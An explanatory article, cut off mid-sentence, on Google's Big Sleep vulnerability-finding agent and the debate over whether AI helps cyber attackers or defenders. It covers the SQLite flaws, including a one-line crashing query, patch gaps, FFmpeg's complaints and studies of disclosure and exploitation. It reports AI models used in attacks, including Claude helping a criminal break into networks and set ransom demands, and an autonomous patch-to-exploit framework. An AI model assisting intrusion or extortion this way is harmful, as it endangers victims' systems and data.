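# Google's Big Sleep and the dispute over whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

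## What Big Sleep does and what the dispute is about

Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unreported security flaws. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws in widely used software. Google Cloud dates Big Sleep's introduction to November 2024. The agent grew out of Project Naptime, a research framework that Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero had described that June.

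Google presents the agent's finds as good news for the people who protect software, and its *A summer of security* lists the agent under the heading of giving defenders an edge. Others see the same finds as a preview of what attackers will soon be able to do. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, cites a Big Sleep find in its section on cyberattacks as evidence of how good AI has become at discovering flaws. The two camps mostly agree on what the agent did but disagree about who gains from it.

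### How the agent works

A language model on its own can read and write about code, but it cannot check whether what it writes is true. Naptime added tools for checking, which Glazunov and Brand based on how human researchers work. A code browser lets the model look up any function and every place that uses it. A Python tool runs small scripts for exact arithmetic or for building complicated inputs. A debugger lets the model run the target program, pause it at a chosen line and inspect its state. A reporter tool lets the model report success, and separate software then checks whether the program crashed.

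Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but found this "highly inefficient" in practice. Instead, they start several independent runs and use that last automatic check to separate the successes from the failures, which is possible because a crash either happens or it doesn't. The framework works with any sufficiently capable model, so the method isn't tied to Google.

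### The SQLite flaw of 2024

In the autumn of 2024, the Big Sleep team tried the agent on SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. They chose it partly because Team Atlanta's AI system had already found a bug there during a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Google Project Zero hoped to find a more serious vulnerability (or "flaw" for short), which is a fault in software that someone could use to do harm.

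The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the programmers' description and the exact lines altered, and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that the change had left unfixed. This method, called variant analysis, is narrower than an open-ended search because it starts from a known flaw or a recent code change and looks for similar flaws nearby. Attackers were already doing it by hand, and Project Zero said one motive for the work was that exploits for variants of already fixed flaws kept turning up in real attacks.

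In the run that succeeded, the model was Gemini 1.5 Pro and the change concerned search conditions shared between several branches of a query. From the description the model guessed that SQLite might mishandle such conditions in queries on virtual tables, whose rows a piece of code computes on request. It read the functions involved, adapted the test that had come with the change and ran it in the debugger. The test failed for a dull reason: it needed a module that this copy of SQLite did not include. So the model searched for a virtual table that was included, settled on `generate_series`, which simply lists numbers, and wrote queries for that. The program crashed. The model then worked out the cause and gave a one-line query that triggers it:

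`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The harmless-looking query generates the numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps the row whose row number is 1. Because a row number is not an ordinary column, SQLite marks a condition on it with the special column number -1. Any code that reads column numbers has to handle that value, but the function that plans queries on `generate_series` did not. It subtracted 1 from the column number, so that the columns for start, stop and step became 0, 1 and 2, and used the result as a position in a short array. For the row number, the result was -2, so the program wrote to memory two places before the start of the array.

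What happens next depends on how the program was built. The agent had a debug build, which contains assertions, checks that halt the program when a condition that should always hold is false. One assertion required the position to be between 0 and 2, and its failure caused the crash. Release builds omit the assertions. When Project Zero tested a release build, the stray write overwrote part of a pointer (a stored memory address) that the program uses again moments later. The team judged the result likely exploitable but noted that the effect varies with the compiler and its settings.

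Google's researchers reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day with a patch, a change to the code that removes a flaw. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so SQLite's users were never at risk from it.

Google Project Zero called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used real-world software. Each qualifier matters because Team Atlanta had earlier found a bug in the same program. Project Zero reported that the flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent started from, and that the model's account of what it was looking for stayed vague until it had a specific crash to explain. The agent ended up finding a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for, which Project Zero noted also happens to human researchers. The announcement doesn't include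 the number of runs that found nothing, so readers can't calculate a success rate from this case.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

The standard automated way to find such flaws is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. SQLite's developers and others had fuzzed it for years. A one-line query that crashes the program seems like the kind of input a fuzzer should find.

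Earlier fuzzing missed the flaw partly because OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects, tested a version of SQLite built without `generate_series`, and another fuzzing setup contained an older copy of the function, without the mistake. Project Zero therefore ran a fuzzer called AFL on the same program the agent had used, after confirming that the sample inputs contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours, and adding the keywords to its dictionary did not seem to help much. AFL keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code, but that was a poor guide for finding this flaw, and the fuzzer seemed to need a starting example already very close to the crashing query.

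This test was fair but narrow. AFL is badly suited to SQL because most of the random variations it makes are invalid queries, which SQLite rejects at once. The Big Sleep team thought at the time that a fuzzer written specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The test therefore shows that the agent could find something a general-purpose fuzzer missed, but not whether it was the better tool overall. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI*, which covers later work on Chrome's JavaScript engine, still describes the two methods as complementary.

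### Zero-days and N-days

If the faulty code had gone out in a release, what happened next would have depended on who found it first. The most useful definition of a zero-day here is a flaw that attackers know about or use before a fix exists, but usage varies. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, applies the word to any flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. The SQLite flaw fits that definition, and ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* calls it one. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, uses a much stricter definition. Its annual count, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), includes only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public, and there is no sign that anyone did that with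 the SQLite flaw.

An N-day is a flaw that is public and usually fixed, but still open on systems whose owners have not updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix in the original software and its arrival on users' machines. During that time, an attacker can use the fix to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *Stronger with every update* (2026), by Google's Chrome security team, reports that a fix in Chrome's public source code usually takes weeks to reach the version most people run, and users then still have to restart the browser. Flaws that become public normally receive a CVE, an entry in a shared catalog with a number such as CVE-2025-6965.

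None of this happened with the SQLite flaw, because it was fixed before release. That was an excellent result for defenders, but it is a slightly misleading example, since most of the trouble with flaws comes after release.

### Why both sides can use the same result

The run ended with a short report containing a query that crashes the program, the line where it fails, and an explanation of why. A maintainer can reproduce the problem with the query, use the line and the explanation to work out a repair, and then run the query again to check whether the repair worked.

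An attacker would want the same report but would have more work left to do. An exploit is input or code that uses a flaw to achieve an attacker's aim, such as reading private data or taking control of a machine, and a query that only crashes SQLite does neither. Still, Xiao and colleagues count a reliable crash among the hardest steps toward an exploit, because it proves that someone has found the flaw, understands what triggers it and can trigger it at will. An ability that can be used for both protection and harm is called dual-use. CyberSecEval 2, the paper that introduced the Meta benchmark on which Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime, had already said that progress in this field would help defenders find and rank flaws while "helping attackers more quickly develop offensive capabilities."

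Turning the crash into an exploit could have taken considerable work. The faulty line writes only a small whole number, the position of a condition in the query, and an attacker would have had to use that to gain control over the program. They would also have needed a target that included `generate_series` and let them run their own queries. In Project Zero's expert judgment, the corrupted pointer was "likely exploitable", but the run did not test this.

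### Four tasks and one balance

The dispute over Big Sleep concerns at least four tasks: finding a flaw in software, exploiting it, repairing it, and getting the repair to users. People often speak of AI "hacking" or "securing" software as if each were a single ability. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), written before current AI agents existed, separates the tasks in much the same way and treats what follows a discovery as a race between attackers and defenders.

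In practice, these tasks differ in difficulty and speed. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked from 18 Firefox patches and could trigger a crash for 11 of the underlying flaws, but it turned only two of them into working exploits. On the defenders' side, the historical figures that Lohn and Jackson used show that patches were written quickly but installed slowly. About 80 percent of flaws had a patch ready by the day they became public, yet after a hundred days only about half of all machines had patches against half of all flaws. These historical figures predate attackers' and defenders' use of today's AI, so they are better evidence that the tasks differ than of how long each one takes now.

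The offense-defense balance is the question of whether a technology makes attack or defense relatively cheaper and more successful. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, trace the term to military and strategic studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win. For software the comparison has to run over all four tasks. Take a single flaw on a single machine that is already in use. The attacker wins if

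time to find + time to exploit < time to find + time to repair + time to deliver,

where the left side is the attacker's time and the right side the defender's. Finding appears in both sums. If AI cut it to almost nothing for everyone, the outcome would turn on whether exploiting takes longer than repairing and delivering together. In the SQLite case there was nothing to deliver, since no release contained the flaw, which is why catching flaws before release is so attractive to Google. The sums are not independent, however. A published patch shortens the attacker's search, and an attacker choosing among many flaws needs only one that the defender has missed or not yet closed.

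Much of the disagreement arises because writers focus on different terms among these. When the Big Sleep team wrote of an "asymmetric advantage for defenders", they were thinking mainly of finding, though they hoped that good explanations of each flaw would make repair easier too. Murphy and Stone use the same SQLite find as an example of what a rich and skilled company can do, but argue that most organizations are nothing like Google because they run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In their view, the weak point for these organizations is delivery, which a better flaw-finder at Google does little to improve directly.

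Defenders also can't put all their effort into either finding flaws or patching them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue that defenders work through with limited capacity, while the number of attackers interested in each flaw grows for as long as it stays open. In this model, discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks. In one scenario, patching improves enough, but discovery does not keep up with the growth in attackers. This mathematical result depends on the model's assumptions, but it counts against treating either task as a substitute for the other.

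Nobody has yet produced an overall assessment of the four tasks that most experts accept. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists forty-four ways AI might affect the balance and concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer. Bengio and colleagues also treat the balance as unsettled, and expect it to depend partly on who gets access to the models, what research receives funding and what standards govern deployment. They identify one disadvantage for defenders, which is that operators of critical systems hesitate to adopt AI tools without a standard way to assure their quality, a hesitation attackers do not share.

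## Does finding flaws first give defenders the advantage?

Google has never published its case as a formal argument, but its staff have supplied nearly all the parts:

1. Defenders can search code before its release, when there are no users to attack. Google Project Zero (2024) wrote that finds at this stage leave "no scope for attackers to compete".
2. Defenders "own and control these systems", so they can turn a discovery into a repair. The phrase comes from Sandra Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*; she is a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence.
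3. Somebody repairs what defenders find, and the repair reaches users before an attack does. Neither Joyce nor Project Zero spells this step out, but the argument fails without it.

Google's 2024 policy paper *Secure, Empower, Advance* concludes that AI can reverse the "defender's dilemma", in which attackers can pick from many targets and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. The paper attributes this partly to resources, since most organizations have no security staff and the large ones get more alerts than they can handle. It also attributes it to secrecy, because attackers can keep a flaw to themselves and use it for years. Big Sleep bears most directly on the secrecy problem. More than 40 percent of the zero-days that Google discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws, which are what variant analysis looks for. Google hoped that AI would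 help make every organization a competent defender, but called success "by no means assured".

Google Cloud has since added a qualification about timing. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza (2026), the company's chief operating officer, expects that AI will eventually check code as people write it, making that code harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he sees a "critical window of risk" because attackers can also use AI to find flaws in software already in use. He doesn't estimate how long this period will last. He concedes that most organizations could not fix every flaw even before AI began finding more. This is a large concession because it means the third step was already failing in many places.

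### CVE-2025-6965

Google's best-known example of AI helping defenders is a second SQLite flaw, from the summer of 2025. Google said this was the first time an AI agent had helped to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* gives the fullest account of what happened. A Google spokesperson told the outlet that GTIG had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. GTIG passed its few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. According to Joyce, a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, knowing an attack was close.

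The flaw concerns aggregate queries, which compute things like sums over many rows. SQLite numbers the columns that such a query uses. According to Google's technical report, which Alan Coopersmith of Oracle reposted to a mailing list, past 32,767 columns the number no longer fits in the 16 bits reserved for it and turns negative. SQLite then uses the negative number as an array position and writes outside the array, much as in the 2024 case. Google warns that this could let an attacker run code remotely.

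As with the 2024 flaw, an attacker first needs a way to run their own SQL on the target. SQLite's developers point out that anyone who can do that can already halt a database with valid queries. Corrupting memory is worse, but Google's description of the flaw as "critical" in its announcement seems a bit strong. Google's own catalog entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 ("high") and the attack complexity as high.

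The same entry names the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The two worked from clues supplied by people who track attackers. How much the agent contributed depends on how far those clues had already narrowed the search, and nobody outside Google can tell. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the clues. It may have had good reason, since publishing the clues could have shown the attackers how Google noticed them, but the claim of an imminent attack therefore rests on Google's word. As of April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a proof of concept for the flaw and no active exploitation, which one would expect whether an attack had been foiled or none had been close.

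Even on Google's account, the case fits its general argument poorly. The attackers found this flaw first, in software that had already shipped, so defenders had lost the advantage of searching before release. Google found the flaw in time because it had intelligence about the attackers, which few defenders have. Google also does not own SQLite or control most of the systems that contain it. The case does show that an agent can help defenders catch up quickly once they know something is wrong.

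### How long the fix took to travel

Other companies build SQLite into their products, so a repaired version doesn't protect those products' users until the companies adopt it. Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero calls this wait for adoption the "upstream patch gap". He argues that a flaw is fixed for end users only once the update is on their devices. By that standard, CVE-2025-6965 took a long time to fix.

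| Date | Event | Days after SQLite's release |
|---|---|---|
| June 28, 2025 | SQLite releases version 3.50.2 with the fix | 0 |
| July 15, 2025 | Google publishes the CVE entry | 17 |
| August 25, 2025 | Google publishes technical details | 58 |
| September 2025 | Security notices linked to the entry; Apple's systems need version 26 | 65 to 94 |
| April 14, 2026 | Siemens adds two of its products to the entry | 290 |

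The starting date is uncertain by about two days, which hardly matters in a gap of months. SQLite's own list puts the fix in a release of June 28, but Google's timeline dates the report to June 28 and the fix to June 30. The CVE entry gives 10 p.m. UTC on June 27, which is midnight at the start of June 28 in central Europe.

The later dates are harder to interpret. The entry lists Apple's phone, computer, watch, television and headset systems as affected in every version before 26, but it doesn't give the exact day of Apple's fix, hence the range. Siemens's information entered the catalog on April 14, but the company may have shipped corrected versions of the two products, RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW and SIDIS Prime, well before that. The 290 days therefore measure how long it took until customers could learn of the problem from the catalog, not how long the repair took. Attackers also may not be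 able to run SQL in every listed product.

The gap had still not fully closed by September 2026. In CIRCL's data, the Linux company Red Hat marked 1,151 product entries as fixed and nine as still affected, while its competitor SUSE still had 452 affected entries. These entries are combinations of product and package, so they are a poor guide to the number of machines. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System is a public forecast of attacks, not a record of them. On September 22, nearly fifteen months after SQLite published a fix, it put the chance that someone would exploit the flaw within 30 days at about 73 percent, higher than for 99 percent of flaws.

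### FFmpeg and the people who write the fixes

SQLite's developers had a release out within days, but FFmpeg depends almost entirely on volunteers. Its software decodes audio and video in Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and many other products. In *fuzzer and security issues*, FFmpeg maintainer Michael Niedermayer (2025) asked other developers in August 2025 for help with a surge of reports. He mentioned "google big sleep" as a new source of fully AI-generated reports and called the stream of security issues "a factor in the 8.0 release being late". A late release can delay repairs that are already finished.

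Only some of these reports came from Big Sleep. Niedermayer counted 17 open security flaws and 57 open issues of all kinds from the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, but gave no figure for Big Sleep. His message is good evidence that reports can arrive faster than people can handle them, but weaker evidence that Big Sleep caused the delay.

The quarrel became public that autumn. By then Big Sleep had sent FFmpeg more reports, most of them of low or medium severity and without patches, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The report that prompted the public dispute described a flaw in a decoder for a LucasArts video format. The flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, but It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that they also asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search "people's hobby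 code" with AI and leave the repairs to volunteers.

The volunteers have a point about the labor, but their argument about the game's age is weaker, because an attacker can make a new malicious file in an old format if an installed program still opens it. Some outsiders sided with Google. Skye Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, cites Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard, who regards publishing flaws as a public good even when it temporarily burdens maintainers. Jacobs also reports that Nick Wellnhofer stopped maintaining libxml2, another widely used component, because of the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay. If finding more flaws drives maintainers away, fewer flaws can end up being fixed.

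Part of the anger was about Google's deadlines. Under Google Project Zero's (2019) rule, developers have 90 days to fix a flaw before Google publishes the details. If they release a fix sooner, Google publishes the details 30 days after the fix. On July 29, 2025, Project Zero added a trial step, which Big Sleep also adopted. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google announces who received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline falls.

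Willis defends the early notice as a remedy for the upstream patch gap. Companies that build a component into their products learn that a fix is probably coming and can prepare for it. He denies that the notice helps attackers, since it includes no technical details and is "an alert, not a blueprint". He accepts that it may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies, but says these are now a minority of the vendors Project Zero reports to. A great many companies build FFmpeg into their products, so by his reasoning it is the kind of project that needs the notice. But although the notice warns those companies, it also puts pressure on FFmpeg's volunteers. Google has kept the trial going and was still adding notices to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page in November 2026.

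A better reply to the volunteers is to send a fix with the report. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) introduced an agent for this, CodeMender, in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They argued that people alone would find it increasingly hard to keep up with the flaws AI discovers. CodeMender looks for a flaw's underlying cause, using fuzzing and theorem provers (programs that check logical proofs), and writes a patch, which other agents then criticize. When CodeMender launched in October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it and that open-source projects had already accepted many.

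In March 2026, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) announced in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would together give $12.5 million to open-source security, partly to help maintainers deploy fixes. In July, Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to OSS-Fuzz reports on memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that the patched program must compile, the crash must be gone, and the existing tests must still pass. During the trial phase, Google's engineers also read each patch, and projects that ban AI-written code receive no patches.

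This answers much of FFmpeg's complaint, at least in principle. However, Kilian and Ingram concede that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that weren't worth the time it took to review them, and they give no acceptance rate for CodeMender's patches. A maintainer must still decide whether to trust the patch and then release it. After that, the fix has to go through the same steps as the SQLite fix.

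### Organizations that patch late

Murphy and Stone see the last part of that process as the weak point in most organizations. They build on a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When both sides invest little, extra effort helps the attacker, because the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds. When both invest a lot, extra effort helps the defender, because a fixed system contains a finite number of flaws and a thorough search can find them all. The model supports Google's optimism for companies like Google. But it assumes that defenders respond to danger by investing, and Murphy and Stone argue that many companies don't. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

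Two cases from 2017 illustrate the problem. The WannaCry attack, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, came two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. The credit agency Equifax learned of a flaw in March and patched nearly everything within days, but it had no accurate list of its own software and missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans.

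Murphy and Stone believe such companies have mostly escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. They predict that if AI makes attacks easier, small, unremarkable companies will become worth attacking and will have less time to install fixes.

However, the organizations that patch most slowly have the most to gain when developers catch flaws before release, because they then have no fix to install. If Microsoft had found the WannaCry flaw before releasing the code, its customers' slow patching would not have mattered. But only new software brings this benefit, and these organizations run the oldest software.

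### What happened when large firms got a stronger tool

The best data on this dispute come from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding and exploiting flaws than any on public sale. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) followed 13 of these firms from October 2025 to September 2026 and compared them with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese firms from its models throughout, so none of them could join later and affect the comparison. The study compared how much each group changed over time, which removes any constant difference between them.

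Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. High-impact disclosures rose even more, so the extra flaws were not trivial. When Mosk repeated the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the launch caused the rise.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms, and the Chinese ones are smaller and work under stricter disclosure rules. As a check, Mosk also used 26 large non-Chinese firms, stopping in May 2026 because some of them may have gained access after that. That comparison shows a rise of only about 40 percent, although it covers just two months of access. Both comparisons show a rise, but its size is less certain.

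Google was among the 13 firms and was running Big Sleep at the same time, so the study cannot isolate Big Sleep's contribution. Big Sleep cannot account for the overall result, though, because disclosures still roughly double when Google is excluded.

Mosk also looked for the bottleneck that FFmpeg's volunteers complained of but did not find it. Firms with access fixed the flaws that an outside program, the Zero Day Initiative, reported to them at least about as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions passed on fixes as quickly as before. But these figures cover only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed, so they could miss a long queue of unrepaired ones. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while the extra disclosures in Mosk's data come to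 roughly 470 a month. The firms are also some of the richest software companies in the world, and Mosk could not observe whether their users installed the fixes.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. This is the result that sounds best for defenders, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

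An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit two of them, or 2 percent. With a better tool the firm discloses 250, but attackers have no interest in the extra 150. They still exploit two, so the share falls by 60 percent, to 0.8 percent, with no drop in attacks. Mosk calls this dilution and treats the fall in the share as suggestive, not established. The count of attacks is also imprecise. It rules out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction.

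More disclosures could have given attackers more to work with, but there is no sign that they used the additional flaws in the first three months. If Google's argument is right, though, defenders should also find flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, and the number of zero-days should drop.

So far it has not. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure, known as zero-days, fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk points out that this happens almost automatically, because flaws found by scanning code did not come to light through an attack, so each one lowers the zero-day share. The number of zero-days stayed at about four a month across all the firms with access. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and with so few cases, even a large fall would be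 hard to detect in six months.

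## Does the same ability help attackers as much?

Google's researchers first presented the work behind Big Sleep as a test of attacking ability. Glazunov and Brand subtitled their June 2024 post on Project Naptime "Evaluating Offensive Security Capabilities of Large Language Models". Security researchers call any search for ways into a system "offensive", even when they are searching their own software, so the word alone doesn't imply a concern with attackers. But Glazunov and Brand did want to track what models could do in an attack, and they warned that poor tests could lead people to overlook a breakthrough.

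In one of the tests used to evaluate Naptime, a model has to exploit a flaw in a small artificial program, not just find it. In Meta's original paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on this test. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt and 1.00 within ten. So the approach that later helped protect SQLite had already made a model much better at a simple form of attack.

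The argument that this ability helps attackers at least as much as defenders has three premises:

1. Finding a flaw is the same task whoever does it, so a better method of finding flaws is better for both sides.
2. Attackers will get models comparable to the ones that defenders use.
3. An attacker needs only one open flaw, while a defender must close many.

If both sides search equally well, the attacker has the advantage because it needs only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 usable flaws and the defender has an independent 99 percent chance of closing each one. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. To cut that to about 10 percent, the defender would need a 99.9 percent chance of closing each flaw.

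However, this calculation assumes that the attacker finds whatever the defender missed. If both search the same code with similar models, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. Even after finding an open flaw, the attacker in most break-ins still has to reach something valuable without alerting anyone.

### A possible tipping point

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) cites Big Sleep in a warning about attackers. It lists the dozens of flaws Big Sleep found in open-source projects alongside two other results from the summer of 2025. The AI company XBOW topped a US leaderboard for reporting flaws after submitting more than 1,000, and seven teams in a DARPA contest found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time.

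All three were efforts to protect software, so they are evidence about attackers only if finding flaws is the same task for both sides. The essay has separate evidence about actual attackers, including the case of a criminal who used Anthropic's model Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand.

Adkins and colleagues think the balance already favored attackers and that AI threatens to "tip the scales completely". Their main worry is speed. Defenders have long assumed that they have time to patch a flaw after it becomes public, and Adkins and colleagues think this is no longer true. An agent that is merely faster than the best human hackers, or can attack more targets at once, already gives ordinary criminals abilities that used to require rare expertise, even if it doesn't outdo those hackers in every respect.

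The same essay also describes how defenders might catch up, though Adkins and colleagues call all of it speculation. AI would first make it easier for many more researchers to find flaws, and companies would then make this work routine. Later, developers would find and repair flaws automatically before release, much as Google hopes. Finally, organizations would use agents to patch the software they had bought, without waiting for the vendor. This last step could remove much of the wait that followed the 2025 SQLite fix, but customers might break the products they patched, and it is unclear who would be liable.

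### What attackers have done so far

In May 2026, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets but made errors that probably hindered them. Google told the vendor about the flaw, and the vendor patched it.

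GTIG has high confidence that a model helped both find and exploit the flaw, based on features of the exploit's code such as an invented severity score and textbook-style explanatory notes. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and left the programming to AI.

The flaw also differed from Big Sleep's finds in SQLite. The tool ran as its developer had written it, but the developer had made a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Exploiting a mistake like this doesn't normally crash anything, so Naptime's usual check could not have confirmed it. Both cases involved the broader ability to read code and notice what its author overlooked.

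GTIG's November report describes an attack method closer to Big Sleep's. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that GTIG found an attack framework on an exposed server. The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, identifies the likely flaw, then writes and runs an exploit, all without human involvement. Two months earlier, GTIG had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. GTIG did not attribute the attacks to a specific group or state.

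Big Sleep also starts from code changes, but it looks for related flaws that a change left unfixed, while the attackers' framework looks for the flaw the change just fixed. The attackers' search is much easier, but it yields exploits only for N-days, for which defenders already have a fix and still need to get it to users.

Attackers' use of AI also produces a lot of junk. Within days of the October 21 patches for two PHP flaws, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared, but Otto reports that most didn't work. The results were more serious for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers, which attackers had already used as zero-days in August. Researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations and apparently also relied on language models.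 The one advantage GTIG sees for defenders is that autonomous attack tools leave noisy traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, as would be expected if AI were helping them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the first eight months of the year with 2025. The figures below come from *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) and *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). The N-day row is the difference between the two rows above it.

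| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws in total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | about 10.5 | about 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month | about 2.5 | about 7 |

N-days per month nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by less than half. GTIG thinks it "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyze patches and published exploit code than to look for new flaws. August was an exception, with 22 zero-days. If the average of 11 covers all eight months, August accounts for more than half of the rise in zero-days since 2025, and one month is not enough to establish a trend.

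Disclosures also grew, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. GTIG has seen attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. This weakens the claim that defenders must close every flaw, because attackers will never use most of them. But defenders can't be sure in advance which ones are safe to ignore.

AI-found flaws may be more useful to attackers than most flaws. Half of the flaws that GTIG thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest. GTIG attributes this largely to researchers pointing their agents at sensitive software. In one case, Hacktron's AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. The find was meant to help defenders, but once the flaw was disclosed, attackers could use it against anyone who hadn't patched. GTIG saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five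 more groups followed within a week.

Even so, Mascellino reports that GTIG calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend. The data are also incomplete because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an entry.

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared 1,061 AI-found flaws with the list of exploited flaws kept by his company, VulnCheck, and found 14 matches, or 1.3 percent. VulnCheck's rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4 percent, so he concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attackers.

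The two rates are not quite comparable, however. Garrity calculated the 1.4 percent by dividing all the flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones, by the number published in the same six months. The AI-found flaws are presumably mostly recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them. Among all flaws published in that half-year, attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days, or roughly 0.6 percent. AI-found flaws might therefore be somewhat more attractive to attackers than other flaws of the same age, but 14 cases are too few to tell.

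GTIG's and VulnCheck's figures also leave out much of what the dual-use argument is about, because attackers who find a flaw with AI don't report it. The flaw enters the data only if somebody notices the attack. The 1.3 percent is better evidence about a narrower risk, that defenders help attackers by publishing the flaws AI finds, and so far that risk looks modest. Garrity concludes that stronger models are currently more likely to help defenders, but he expects their effect to become clearer as more people get access to them.

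His data on timing support GTIG's view that attackers have gained most from N-days. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

Counts of real attacks depend on what attackers want as well as on what AI can do. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) isolated ability by having AI systems both attack and repair the same flaws. They built five test environments around flaws with no public description or fix, so the systems couldn't look up the answers. Four used flaws the researchers had investigated in existing software, and the fifth was a variant they constructed. Fixed grading programs scored each attempt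 from 0 to 1.

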